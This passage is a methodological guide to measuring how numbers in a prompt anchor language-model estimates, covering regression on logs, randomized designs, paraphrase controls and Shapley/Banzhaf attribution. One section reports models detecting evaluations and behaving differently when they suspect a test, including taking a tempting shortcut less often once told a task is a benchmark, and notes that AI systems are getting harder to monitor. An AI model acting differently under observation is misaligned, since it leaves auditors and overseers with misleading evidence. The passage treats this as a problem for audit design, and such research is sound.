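If the auditor in the house example sets u with a random-number generator, u can't be related to x, so regressing y on u alone gives 0.2 even though x is missing from the equation. A factorial design prevents such a relationship by running every combination of the chosen feature values. When there are too many combinations to run, researchers sample from them, and in a conjoint design they usually draw each feature at random, independently of the others.

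In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) in effect ran a policy-capturing study of investment advice. They invented 1,000 clients who differed in ten main characteristics, including age, income, savings, debt, risk tolerance and investment timeline. The values they used allow about 165 million combinations, so they chose profiles by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a limited number of cases evenly over each characteristic's range. No correlation among the numerical characteristics they checked exceeded 0.07. GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 then divided each client's money among 20 products, such as index funds, savings accounts and Treasury bonds, in percentages that had to add up to 100.

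For each of seven asset classes, Ross and Lo tried ridge regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can capture curves and interactions. They kept whichever predicted better on clients left out of the fitting. They then converted each feature's importance into a share of the total and summed the squared shares, so a score of 1 means that one feature has all the importance. They consider this score interpretable only when R² is high.

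For GPT-4o's allocation to equities, R² was 0.88 and the concentration score was 0.78. Almost all of that score came from the client's stated risk tolerance, whose share was 88.2% (0.882² is about 0.78). The share was lower in the newer models, at 55% for GPT-5.4, 54% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 69% for GPT-5.4 Nano. For tax-advantaged accounts, the most important feature in all four models was whether the client had an education goal. This is reasonable, since the options included a college savings plan.

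Requiring GPT-4o to search the web before answering cut risk tolerance's share for its cash holdings from 82% to 42%. For its equities, Ross and Lo's text reports a 16% rise in concentration. But their appendix shows the share falling from 88% to 81%, which implies that concentration fell by about 16%, so the sign in the text is probably a misprint.

The features in the profiles varied almost independently of one another, so a correlation with age or income can't explain why risk tolerance dominates. But a feature's importance share doesn't measure its pull on the estimate, because the share has no direction or units and depends on how widely the experimenters varied each feature. Ross and Lo also report correlations only for age, income, savings, debt and dependents, while their statistical models used features such as liquid assets and savings rate, which may overlap with those.

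Conjoint studies usually report a quantity that is easier to interpret, the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability of choosing an option when one attribute changes, with the other attributes averaged over their joint distribution. For numerical estimates, the equivalent is the average change in the estimate. The standard version assumes that one task doesn't affect the next and that the order of the options doesn't matter. Starting a new conversation for every prompt satisfies the first assumption, but a language model's answers can still depend on the order of the options.

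In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) therefore randomized the order too. They asked twelve mostly older models to pick one of five invented hotels. A top guest rating raised the chance of a recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0. Being first on the list was worth about $12 a night on average. For one model this advantage was about ten times the average, so pooled effects can misrepresent individual models.

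Randomizing details independently can produce unrealistic prompts, such as one about a 75-year-old with a 30-year investment timeline, or someone with $8 million in savings and an income of $15,000. In the house example, a random figure might be five times what the description suggests, and a model that gives ordinary guesses a weight of 0.2 might give almost no weight to that one, as if it were a typing error. The regression's average would then be correct for the randomized prompts but might not apply to the prompts people actually send.

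Ross and Lo name realistic profiles as future work. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used 800 real households from a US survey that asked the same people about their risk tolerance in 2007 and 2009, and changed only that answer in the prompt. Each step on the four-level question moved the recommended share of stocks by 19.5 to 28.5 percentage points across seven current models, while repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points. The strong dependence on stated risk tolerance is therefore not an artefact of unrealistic profiles. An auditor who can rerun logged prompts could similarly add a random amount to each customer's figure and regress the new estimate on that amount. The slope in the house example is again 0.2, and the prompts remain believable if the amounts are modest.

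### Curves, round numbers and repeated answers

Fitting a single weight means assuming that every extra dollar in the customer's figure has the same effect. Bakshi and colleagues tested a similar assumption by giving each of 100 households every possible answer on a risk scale from 0 to 10. The recommended share of stocks rose by 5.3 to 7.8 points per step, almost linearly in the middle of the scale, and flattened at the top. At an answer of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 clients, whatever their age or wealth. An equation that adds an effect of age to an effect of risk tolerance would wrongly predict different recommendations for those clients. If very low and very high figures both raise the estimate, the fitted slope can be close to zero even though the figure matters. Giving each range of figures its own weight, or using a random forest, can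 reveal such patterns if the logs contain enough cases of each kind.

Models also round. In Ross and Lo's study, 89 to 100% of the percentages that the models gave without web search were multiples of 5. Suppose a model rounds valuations to the nearest $10,000 and the customer's figure adds $3,000 before rounding. About seven in ten valuations will stay the same, and the other three will rise by $10,000. The average change over many varied houses is still $3,000, but a test on only a few houses could show no effect or a large one. Rounding can also make estimates match the customer's figure by coincidence. If customers and the model both often use multiples of $50,000, some estimates will equal the customer's figure exactly even if the model ignored it.

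Repeated answers are a problem because they look like more evidence than they are. Suppose an auditor collects 100 answers for each of 50 houses, each with one customer's figure. Half of the variation that the regression leaves unexplained is common to all answers about the same house, perhaps because the description mentions a sea view that the auditor didn't code. For estimating the weight on the customer's figure, the 5,000 answers are worth only

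5,000 / (1 + 99·0.5) ≈ 99

independent ones. An auditor who counts them as 5,000 gets a standard error about seven times too small. Collecting 1,000 answers per house would raise the effective number only to 100, whereas doubling the number of houses would double it.

The simplest remedy is to average the answers to each prompt before fitting the regression. Another is to compute confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) does this with 185,271 valid scores that came from only 20 tasks. Reading probabilities instead of sampling answers doesn't avoid the problem. *Anchors in the Machine* compares the probabilities of 101 candidate answers under two anchors, and treats the p-values only as diagnostics because all 101 come from the same pair of prompts. Real traffic also contains repeats, such as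 a customer who asks about one house ten times.

### Comparing rival reference points

Besides ranking weights in one equation, an auditor can use regression to test several rules for what the reference point might be and see which one predicts the estimates best. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) did this in *Searching for the Reference Point* for people choosing between lotteries. In research on such choices, a reference point is the level from which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses.

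Suppose a person must choose between a lottery with a 50% chance of paying 100 (otherwise nothing) and one with a 25% chance of paying 75 (otherwise 25). Under the MaxMin rule, the reference point is the most the person can be sure of getting, which is 25, so a payoff of zero counts as a loss. Under MinMax, it is 75, the smaller of the two top prizes. Under the status quo rule, it is what the person already has, so no outcome counts as a loss. The other three candidate reference points were the most probable payoff, the lottery's expected value, and the lottery's whole distribution of outcomes.

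Baillon and colleagues gave 70 such choices to 139 students and employees at a university in Moldova, with prizes of up to a week's salary. They selected choices that had low correlations with one another, and the rules predicted widely different reference points across them. They then used the same equation for the value of a lottery under all six rules, with the same treatment of risk and losses, so that only the reference point differed. A Bayesian hierarchical model estimated how probable each rule was for each person, using the whole group's answers to make the individual estimates more stable.

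The status quo and MaxMin each accounted for about 30% of people, the lottery's own distribution for 20%, and MinMax for 10%. The top two rules stayed ahead under other assumptions, but the third rule's share was less stable. When Baillon and colleagues removed probability distortion from the rules that give each lottery its own reference point, the share for the lottery's distribution fell to 10% and MaxMin's rose to 44%.

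To apply the method to valuations, an auditor would fit the equation once with the customer's figure, once with the last number and once with the listing price, and compare the predictions on held-out logs. A common alternative is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. A lower AIC is better. Suppose two versions have the same k and errors that follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of $40,000 for the first and $40,400 for the second. With 1,000 independent logs, the first version's AIC is lower by 2·1,000·ln(1.01), or about 20, which makes the data roughly 21,000 times as likely under that version. A 1% difference in error can therefore be enough to choose between the versions, but only if the logs are independent.

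Some rules also make the same predictions. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) used AIC to compare explanations of how nine language models estimate quantities such as the ratio of two line lengths. One candidate was a straight line, and another was a weighted average of the true value and a fixed prior belief. In its basic form the weighted average is also a straight line, so goodness of fit can't distinguish the two. A third candidate updated the prior after every trial. Ma and colleagues therefore also changed the conditions, for example by blurring the images, to see whether the weight on the prior rose as it should. When they put a numerical range for earlier observations in the instructions, the evidence for trial-by-trial updating fell sharply, and a deliberately biased range increased the errors.

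The comparison ranks only the listed rules, so one of them will come first even if the real reference point is not on the list. In the lottery experiment, no rule reached a probability of 50% for 32 of the 139 people. Baillon and colleagues suggest that these people may have switched between rules or used a shortcut that the model doesn't include.

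## Changing one number in the prompt

An auditor who can rerun the model can test a suspected reference point directly by changing only that number in the context and comparing the answers. Because the auditor chooses the number, the test avoids the omitted-variable bias that affects analysis of the logs. The test's weakness is that changing a number also changes the text's tokens, and sometimes its length or meaning, and the model may be responding to any of these.

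### The procedure

For the house valuation, an auditor could proceed as follows.

1. Run the prompt 100 times without the neighbour's sentence. Suppose the median is $450,000. This baseline shows how much the answers vary by themselves, and which figures are low or high for this model.
2. Add the sentence with a low figure, $300,000, and run the prompt 100 times. Then do the same with a high figure, $600,000. Both versions mention a neighbour with an opinion, so the mere mention can't explain a difference between them.
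3. Run a matched control, in which a string of X's with the same number of tokens replaces the figure. This rules out the extra length and the rest of the sentence as explanations for a shift away from the baseline.
4. Compare medians, never single answers, to rule out chance. If the answers have a standard deviation of $40,000, the gap between two medians of 100 answers has a standard error of about $7,000.
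5. If the model picks from a list of options, shuffle the list between runs. Otherwise a preference for the letter C, or for the last option, can look like a preference for a number.
6. Repeat everything with other houses and other figures, to rule out a quirk of one description or one string of digits.

Suppose the medians are $380,000 with the low figure, $520,000 with the high one and $452,000 with the X's. The anchoring index is 140/300, or 0.47. The control median is almost exactly what linear interpolation between the other two medians gives for a figure of $450,000, so there is little sign of a presence effect.

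*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* followed most of these steps with 100 questions from a public collection for anchoring research. A sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor, and the results average over 20 random orders of the nine answer options. Compared with the matched controls, low anchors lowered the expected answer and high anchors raised it in all four models. A presence effect alone would have moved the answers in the same direction under both anchors. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the shifts were −0.141 and +0.202 as fractions of the range of options. The options span the distance between the two anchors, so the gap between these shifts, 0.34, is roughly comparable to an anchoring index. The gap was 0.25 for the base version of Qwen and 0.08 to 0.09 for the two Llama models.

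### A hundred questions and eleven models

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models with two simpler designs and a question set called SynAnchors. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, drafted the questions, and people selected and checked them.

Sixty questions use the two-step format, in which the model first says whether the answer is higher or lower than an anchor. One is how many billion cubic metres of water commercial avocado growers use worldwide each year, with a reference answer of 6.9 and anchors of 3.65 and 10.85. Huang and colleagues collected 100 answers under each anchor. They counted a question as anchored if the two groups differed significantly and the index exceeded 0.4, the bottom of the range they give for people (0.4 to 0.6). For the avocado question, the two medians would have to be more than 2.88 billion cubic metres apart.

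Each of the other 40 questions follows a sentence containing an irrelevant number. One mentions 514 notifications on a phone and then asks how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter (about 15). The test compares 100 answers with the sentence to 100 without it, and requires a significant difference and an R-Error above 0.2. A model that normally answers 15 reaches this cut-off by answering 18, which is a 20% change but only 0.6% of the way to 514. The percentages from the two formats aren't comparable because their cut-offs require answers to move very different distances toward the number in the prompt.

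Overall, Huang and colleagues counted between 22.0% and 60.5% of questions as anchored, depending on the model. Qwen3-235B in thinking mode had the lowest share, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 25.0% and GPT-4o at 27.3%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was at 34.7% and GPT-4o-mini at 37.0%. These figures are out of date, since the newest of the 11 models date from 2025 and their developers have since replaced them.

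The highest figure, 60.5% for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, is also less reliable than it looks. Huang and colleagues excluded any question for which they could extract fewer than 30 usable answers per group, and the smallest models often failed to give a usable answer. Qwen's published percentages are consistent with each other only if 38 of the 100 questions counted, including just two from the two-step format. At the low end, the two reasoning models and GPT-4o differ by about five questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces anchoring, but a gap this small is weak support for that.

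The two-step comparison needs no matched control for the index, because the high and low prompts differ only in the anchor. But the model's "higher" or "lower" answer stays in the conversation, so some of the measured effect may come from the model staying consistent with that answer. The irrelevant-number questions have no control, so a significant R-Error there could come from the number itself or from having any odd sentence before the question.

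### Length, scale and copying

A string of X's matches the length of a number, but it isn't perfectly neutral. "A neighbour thinks the house would sell for about XXXXXXX" looks like a redacted document or an unfinished template, and a model may react to that. The auditor can add a second control that uses a real number equal to the model's own baseline, here $450,000. This version looks normal, and a pull toward the figure wouldn't change the estimate. If the estimates still shift, something other than a pull toward the figure is the cause.

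Numbers also carry hints about scale. Someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords seems to think that the answer could be in the thousands, and a model without better information can reasonably use that hint. An anchor such as 10.85 suggests a measurement with two decimals. To find out how much of an anchor's effect comes from such hints, an auditor can keep the digits and change what they measure, as Strack and Mussweiler did when they switched from height to width. "The county has 600,000 residents" contains nearly the same tokens as the neighbour's guess. If valuations change with the guess but not with the number of residents, the model is treating the figure as a price. That still satisfies premise 2, because the model is responding to the figure's value. Whether the response is reasonable depends on how trustworthy the source is, which a later section discusses.

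A model may also copy a number instead of estimating, a form of dependence that the usual measures describe badly. Suppose 12.6% of answers to the T-shirt prompt copied the intern's $160 and the rest stayed around their average of $63.71. The mean would rise by $12, the same as if every answer had moved an eighth of the way toward $160, but the median would rise by less than a dollar. An anchoring index based on medians therefore stays near 0 until copies become the majority, then jumps to nearly 1.

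The remedy is to look at the whole distribution of answers and count how many exactly match the number in the prompt. Copying is easier to detect when that number is unusual. A model might answer $600,000 without having seen that figure, but if it answers $587,300 after reading $587,300, it has almost certainly copied it.

Multiple-choice designs make copying harder to detect. In the slot-machine experiment, the anchor was one of the nine options in both the anchored prompt and its control, but only the anchored prompt also had it in the opening sentence. A model that tends to choose strings it has already seen would favour that option without estimating anything. The anchor option gained on the correct one in every model. Under high anchors, its score relative to the correct option rose by an average of 7.1 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which multiplies the odds by about 1,200, and by 0.31 in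 the base Llama model, which multiplies them by 1.4. Either copying or a shifted estimate could produce these gains. An experimenter could separate the two by leaving the anchor off the list and checking whether the options nearest to it still gain.

### Harmless edits as a yardstick

Even an edit that should make no difference changes some of a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in counterfactual prompting, using 919 exam questions about patients. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and on 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender.

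Their explanation is that an experimenter can't change a variable in a prompt without also changing the wording, and the model may respond to either. They therefore propose comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase of the same prompt that changes about the same share of tokens. The shares should match because larger edits change more answers. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether a patient could manage a problem at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%.

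Repeated sampling doesn't solve this problem, because it only measures how much the answers to one fixed prompt vary. The paraphrases show how much answers vary between equivalent prompts. Yang and colleagues reanalysed a medical dataset with four kinds of edit, three questions and two Llama models, 24 combinations in total. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers by more than sampling noise would. In 12 of those 14, the effect could not be distinguished from that of paraphrasing the prompt.

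A comparison this strict might miss real effects, so they tested it on cases with a known answer. After swapping the patient's gender, they asked whether the patient was male. The answers flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far above the rate for paraphrases. As a negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. For the smaller model, four of their five measures showed no significant effect and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046). An effect that fails the comparison may still exist, because a paraphrase can also change a text's meaning slightly, which makes the effect of a targeted edit harder to distinguish.

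An auditor can separate the effect of the neighbour's figure from the effect of rewording by checking which way the estimates move. Paraphrases raise some estimates and lower others, so over many houses these shifts should roughly cancel, but a pull toward the neighbour's figure doesn't. Yang and colleagues also found direction useful when they swapped gendered words in biographies and asked Qwen3-32B whether the person was a professor or a nurse. The swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. But changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, which reduces the odds by roughly 40%, and a regression on the direction of the swap detected this very clearly.

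The paraphrase problem is therefore most serious for measures that ignore direction, such as the R-Error, and for audits of a single prompt, where the effects of wording can't average out. For a single house, an auditor can measure these effects by rewriting the number or changing it slightly. Writing $600,000 as "$600k" or "600 thousand dollars" changes the tokens but keeps the value, and raising it to $601,000 is like making the patient a year older. None of these changes should move the valuation much. If they move it by $20,000, then a $25,000 difference between the valuations for two other figures is weak evidence that the model is responding to the figures' values. An auditor can get a better test by running 20 figures between $300,000 and $600,000 and fitting a line through the results, because a quirk of one string of digits then has little influence on the slope.

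Attempts to reduce anchoring raise the same concern. Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two models. Telling the model to think carefully raised the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 36.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 40.0% to 43.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Without a neutral instruction of similar length for comparison, it is hard to tell whether these small increases come from what the instruction asks. Asking the model to set its own criteria before answering lowered Llama's share to 24.7% but left Qwen's at 40.8%. Providing background facts raised Llama's share to 50.5%. The published example is that the UK has about 27.8 million households, so this remedy could add another number to the context.

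### Rewrites that change too much

Sometimes an auditor can't change only the number. A pasted email might say that the neighbour expects "$600,000, a third more than your own guess", and a different figure would make the sentence false. Another language model can rewrite the email so that it stays coherent, but it may also correct the spelling, soften the tone or shorten the text.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a correction for this while studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. To measure the effect of some attribute of a text on its score, an experimenter would normally compare the original with a rewrite that lacks the attribute. They rewrite the text a second time to restore the attribute, and compare the two rewrites:

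single-rewrite effect = score(original) − score(rewrite)

double-rewrite effect = score(rewrite of the rewrite) − score(rewrite)

In one test, Reber and colleagues measured the effect of beginning a film review with a vowel, which should not change its score. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and, without being asked, fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite effect, which compares the original with the first rewrite, is −2.0, as if the vowel had lowered the score by two points. The double-rewrite effect, which compares the two rewrites, is 0. Over the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate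 stayed close to zero.

The proof that the errors cancel rests on two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the attribute. Removing and restoring a neighbour's figure could easily violate the first assumption, because deleting a figure tends to shorten a text and inserting one tends to lengthen it. The second fails if, for example, the model gives the neighbour's figure less weight when the email is full of typos. The rewriter also can't restore a deleted $600,000 unless the auditor supplies it. An auditor who wants to know how the figure's value affects the valuation can avoid most of these problems by having the rewriter produce one version of the email with $300,000 and another with $600,000, and comparing them. Both versions have then been through the same process, and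 the original is needed only to measure how much the rewriting itself moved the valuation.

### Familiar questions

Memorization can distort the measured pull in either direction. Huang and colleagues, like Jhang, tried to avoid questions whose answers the models already knew. They asked, for example, about the Eiffel Tower's winter shrinkage instead of its height, and tested the models for prior knowledge. This makes anchoring easier to detect, so the 22 to 61% range is not an estimate of how often anchoring occurs in ordinary use, where models know many of the answers.

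*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* cites earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and remained susceptible when they were unsure, whether or not their answers were accurate. For an auditor looking for questions that leave room for an effect, the spread of the baseline answers may therefore be a better guide than their accuracy.

A model may also have learned about the experiment in training. Many textbooks and articles describe Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, often with both the anchors and the median answers. Given a prompt about a wheel stopping at 65 and the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, a model might answer 45% because that is the published median. It might also recognize the experiment and exclude the wheel's number from its estimate. Neither response reveals much about how the model uses a neighbour's guess.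 New topics and new numbers reduce this risk, but public question sets such as SynAnchors, which is free to download, stop being new once later models train on them. A bank's own prompts are safer because they are private.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested, even when the material is new. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) notes that models often write that an interaction is an evaluation and speculate about its objective, and that they occasionally change their behavior in response. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Neo Research found this ability in models from two developers, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

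Classic anchoring prompts, such as one that mentions a slot machine number before asking what a pelican weighs, are probably easier for a model to recognize as tests than an ordinary request for a house price. A model that recognizes the experiment could ignore the slot machine number but still be influenced by the neighbour's figure in a normal conversation. An auditor relying on the classic prompt would then underestimate the anchoring effect.

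Experiments on AI agents suggest that what a model thinks a test measures can matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their success rates on safety tests. Telling them the correct objective or a wrong one shifted the rates substantially, in opposite directions. All six models they studied also did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, so an auditor can't assume that a model will always look better when it suspects a test.

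peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, got a different result with a single added line, which said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. In a task with a tempting shortcut, the line cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share went only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers one task. The two findings are compatible if the mention of agent behaviour was enough for the newer model to guess the objective.

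Neither experiment involved numerical estimates, but an auditor can use the same design. The auditor runs the prompt with the low and high figures under each of three opening lines of similar length: one that doesn't mention tests, one that describes the task as a test of resistance to anchoring, and one that gives an unrelated objective such as clear writing. If the index is 0.47 under the first and third lines and 0.1 under the second, the model can reduce the anchor's effect when the prompt reveals what is being tested. A low index from an obvious anchoring test is then poor evidence about ordinary use.

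Searching the model's reasoning for remarks about tests is a weaker check, because a model may suspect a test without writing so. Monitors of AI agents typically read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, but several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It is better to make the prompts hard to distinguish from real ones. An auditor with access to logs can take a real customer conversation, change the figure's digits by a modest amount without changing anything else, and run it again with the bank's usual instructions.

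## Dividing influence among several numbers

If a prompt contains a repeated figure and a fallback that the model uses only when that figure is absent, deleting any one number may not change the answer. Suppose the house prompt contains three removable items: the neighbour's $600,000 in the user's message, a copy of it in a pasted email, and a listing price. The model answers $520,000 whenever the prompt includes the neighbour's figure at least once, $480,000 with only the listing price, and $450,000 with none of the three. Deleting any one item from the full prompt leaves the answer at $520,000, so all three appear to have no effect.

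Adding each item separately to the bare prompt has the opposite problem of overstating the combined effect. The additions raise the valuation by $70,000, $70,000 and $30,000, or $170,000 in total, but all three items together raise it by only $70,000. An auditor can avoid both errors by measuring each item's effect alongside every combination of the other items and averaging the results.

### Shapley and Banzhaf values

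Two common averages come from the theory of cooperative games, which studies how to divide a payoff among players who produced it together. Here the players are the n items, and the payoff v(S) is the model's median valuation when the prompt contains only the items in the set S. The Banzhaf value of item i is the plain average of what it adds, over all 2^(n−1) sets that don't contain it:

Banzhaf(i) = [1 / 2^(n−1)] · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

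The Shapley value weights each set by its size, s:

Shapley(i) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

This is what item i adds on average if the items enter the prompt one by one in random order.

The figure in the user's message raises the model's estimate by $70,000 when added to the bare prompt, by $40,000 when added to the prompt with only the listing price, and by nothing when added to either of the two prompts that already contain the email. The Banzhaf value is the average of these four effects, $27,500. The Shapley value is a weighted average, with weights of 1/3 for the bare prompt, 1/6 for each prompt with one other item and 1/3 for the prompt with both, which gives $30,000.

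| Item | Deleted from full prompt | Added to bare prompt | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure in message | $0 | $70,000 | $27,500 | $30,000 |
| Figure in email | $0 | $70,000 | $27,500 | $30,000 |
| Listing price | $0 | $30,000 | $7,500 | $10,000 |
| Sum | $0 | $170,000 | $62,500 | $70,000 |

Shapley values always add up to the joint effect of all the items, here $70,000, but Banzhaf values may not add up to this total. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) proves that if every subset is tested, the Banzhaf values are exactly the coefficients of a least-squares regression of the payoff on indicators of which items are present.

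In the example, the eight possible prompts form a factorial design, so the three indicators are uncorrelated and each coefficient is the average valuation with the item minus the average without it. Valuations average $520,000 across the four prompts with the figure in the message. For the four without it, they are $450,000, $520,000, $480,000 and $520,000, an average of $492,500. The difference is $27,500, which equals the Banzhaf value because each prompt in the first group has a partner in the second that differs only in that figure.

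*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that the table's other columns come from the same regression with different weights on the prompts. Using only the full prompt and the prompts with one item deleted gives the first column. Using only the bare prompt and the prompts with one item added gives the second. Weights that depend on the number of items give the Shapley values.

The regression explains only part of the variation in the model's answers, with an R² of 0.63. It predicts $475,000 for the bare prompt and $537,500 for the full one, but the model's answers were $450,000 and $520,000. The rest of the variation comes from interactions. The interaction between the two copies is the effect of adding both minus the sum of the effects of adding each alone. It is −$70,000 without the listing price and −$40,000 with it, which averages to −$55,000. A negative interaction means that the items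 are redundant. Items that matter only together, such as a floor area and a price per square metre, would have a positive interaction.

### Copies dilute the credit

Neither value shows that one copy of the neighbour's figure would have been enough. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes this point with two identical contributors. Each gets a Shapley value of one half, although either could be dropped without loss.

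The problem grows with the number of copies. If the prompt contained ten copies of the neighbour's figure and nothing else, each copy would have a Shapley value of $7,000 but a Banzhaf value of only $137. This is because a copy has an effect only when no other copy is present, which is the case in just one of the 512 possible sets of the other nine. An auditor ranking the items by Banzhaf value could easily dismiss all ten.

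*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives each AI agent in a team an identical clone and then adds the clones' scores together. That would work for the ten Shapley values, which sum to $70,000, but not for the Banzhaf values, which sum to less than $1,400. Treating all known copies as one item from the start is safer.

An average over subsets can also include prompts that nobody would send. In an image experiment from *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), a marker made a classifier more likely to recognize a cat when little of the cat was visible, and less likely when much of it was. The Shapley value averages these two effects together. A neighbour's guess might likewise matter a lot when the house description is nearly empty and hardly at all when it is complete. An auditor who cares about complete descriptions should keep the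 full description in every prompt and vary only the suspect numbers.

### Anchoring in six small models

Felipe Valencia-Clavijo applied this approach to anchoring in *Anchors in the Machine*. The first version of the paper used Shapley values, and the current one reports Banzhaf values. Each prompt has four fields: a scene ("The spinner stopped at"), a higher-or-lower question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor, which appears after the scene and again in the higher-or-lower question. Four fields have only 16 subsets, so Valencia-Clavijo tested all of them and recorded the log-probability of 101 candidate answers, from 0% to 100%, for each subset.

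The six models are small and old, the largest being Llama-2-7B. Each was tested on five questions about the make-up of the United Nations, such as the percentage of members that are Asian. Each question had two pairs of anchors, and the anchors in each pair were 55 points apart. The resulting 60 comparisons exclude the classic question about African countries, which Valencia-Clavijo did not score because the models had probably seen it in training.

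With the complete prompt, the expected answer was higher under the high anchor in 58 of the 60 comparisons, but the anchor field's average Banzhaf value was lower in 20 of them. For GPT-Neo-125M, the expected answer rose in all ten comparisons, by 4 to 11 points, while the Banzhaf value fell in eight. The most striking case is Llama-2-7B's estimate of the share of UN members that belong to the European Union. Raising the anchor from 30 to 85 raised the expected answer from 30.9% to 84.2% but lowered the Banzhaf value by 0.42 nats.

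The complete prompts differ only in the anchor, so the anchor must have caused the rise in the expected answer. Valencia-Clavijo treats such cases as conflicting evidence about anchoring, and GPT-Neo-125M gets a negative score in the study's overall ranking. But the mismatch is better explained by what the Banzhaf values measure.

The payoff is the log-probability of one candidate answer, and the study averages the anchor's effect over all 101 candidates with equal weight. This average doesn't always move with the model's estimate. Suppose the candidates are 20%, 50% and 80%, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 under the low anchor and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 under the high one. The expected answer rises from 47% to 75.5%, but the average log-probability falls by 0.92 nats because two of the three candidates become much less likely. The average would also fall if the high anchor made the model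 more likely to begin its answer with a word instead of a percentage, even if the expected answer stayed the same.

The subsets cause a second problem. Deleting the anchor leaves broken text such as "The spinner stopped at." These broken prompts are the same in the low and high conditions, so subtracting one Banzhaf value from the other cancels them. The result is the difference in log-probability between the high and low anchors, averaged over the eight prompts that contain an anchor. Only one of those prompts is complete. Four lack the request for an estimate, and one contains only the number, written twice, and punctuation. The expected answer comes from the complete prompt alone, so the two measures could disagree even with a better payoff.

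To measure how far a number moves the estimate, an auditor should use the expected estimate as the payoff. The Banzhaf value is then in the estimate's units, such as percentage points or, for a house price, dollars, and its sign shows whether the number raises or lowers the estimate. If the payoff is the log-probability of an answer, the Banzhaf value instead shows whether the number makes that answer more likely.

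The auditor can also avoid broken prompts by giving each number a low and a high value instead of deleting it, and running every combination. The regression coefficient for a number is then the average change in the estimate when that number goes from low to high.

### Sampling subsets of a long context

Testing every combination is practical for about ten numbers. Four answers to each of the 1,024 prompts make 4,096 answers. If answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of $40,000, each coefficient has a standard error of $1,250, because every answer helps estimate every coefficient. Spreading the same 4,096 answers over the full prompt and ten single deletions would give a standard error of about $2,900 for each effect.

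A document of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10^29 subsets, too many to test them all. But Banzhaf values are regression coefficients, so an auditor can estimate them from a random sample of subsets. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of subsets needed grows only slightly faster than the number of items. In their tests on eight tabular datasets, with 20 subsets per item, their estimates typically had at most a tenth of the error of earlier sampling methods.

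*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar regression to find which sentences in a context led a language model to its answer. It deletes a random selection of sentences, computes the probability p that the model would still write its original answer, and repeats this 32 to 256 times. It then regresses ln(p/(1 − p)) on indicators of which sentences were kept, with a lasso penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. Without the penalty, the coefficients would estimate Banzhaf values.

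In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences because two sentences accounted for most of the effect. Deleting each sentence separately would have taken 98 runs. Across three benchmarks, ContextCite with 32 subsets matched or beat the alternatives, including deleting sentences one at a time. Each run takes little compute because the model only scores existing text, but the auditor needs access to the model's probabilities.

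For numerical estimates, ContextCite's scores, like Valencia-Clavijo's payoff, don't show whether a piece of context raised or lowered the answer. Suppose a model answers $520,000 after reading a neighbour's figure of $600,000 and an old sale price of $400,000. Deleting the neighbour's figure moves the answer to $440,000, and deleting the sale price moves it to $580,000. Either deletion makes "$520,000" less likely, so both sentences get positive scores, even though the neighbour's figure raised the answer and the sale price lowered it.

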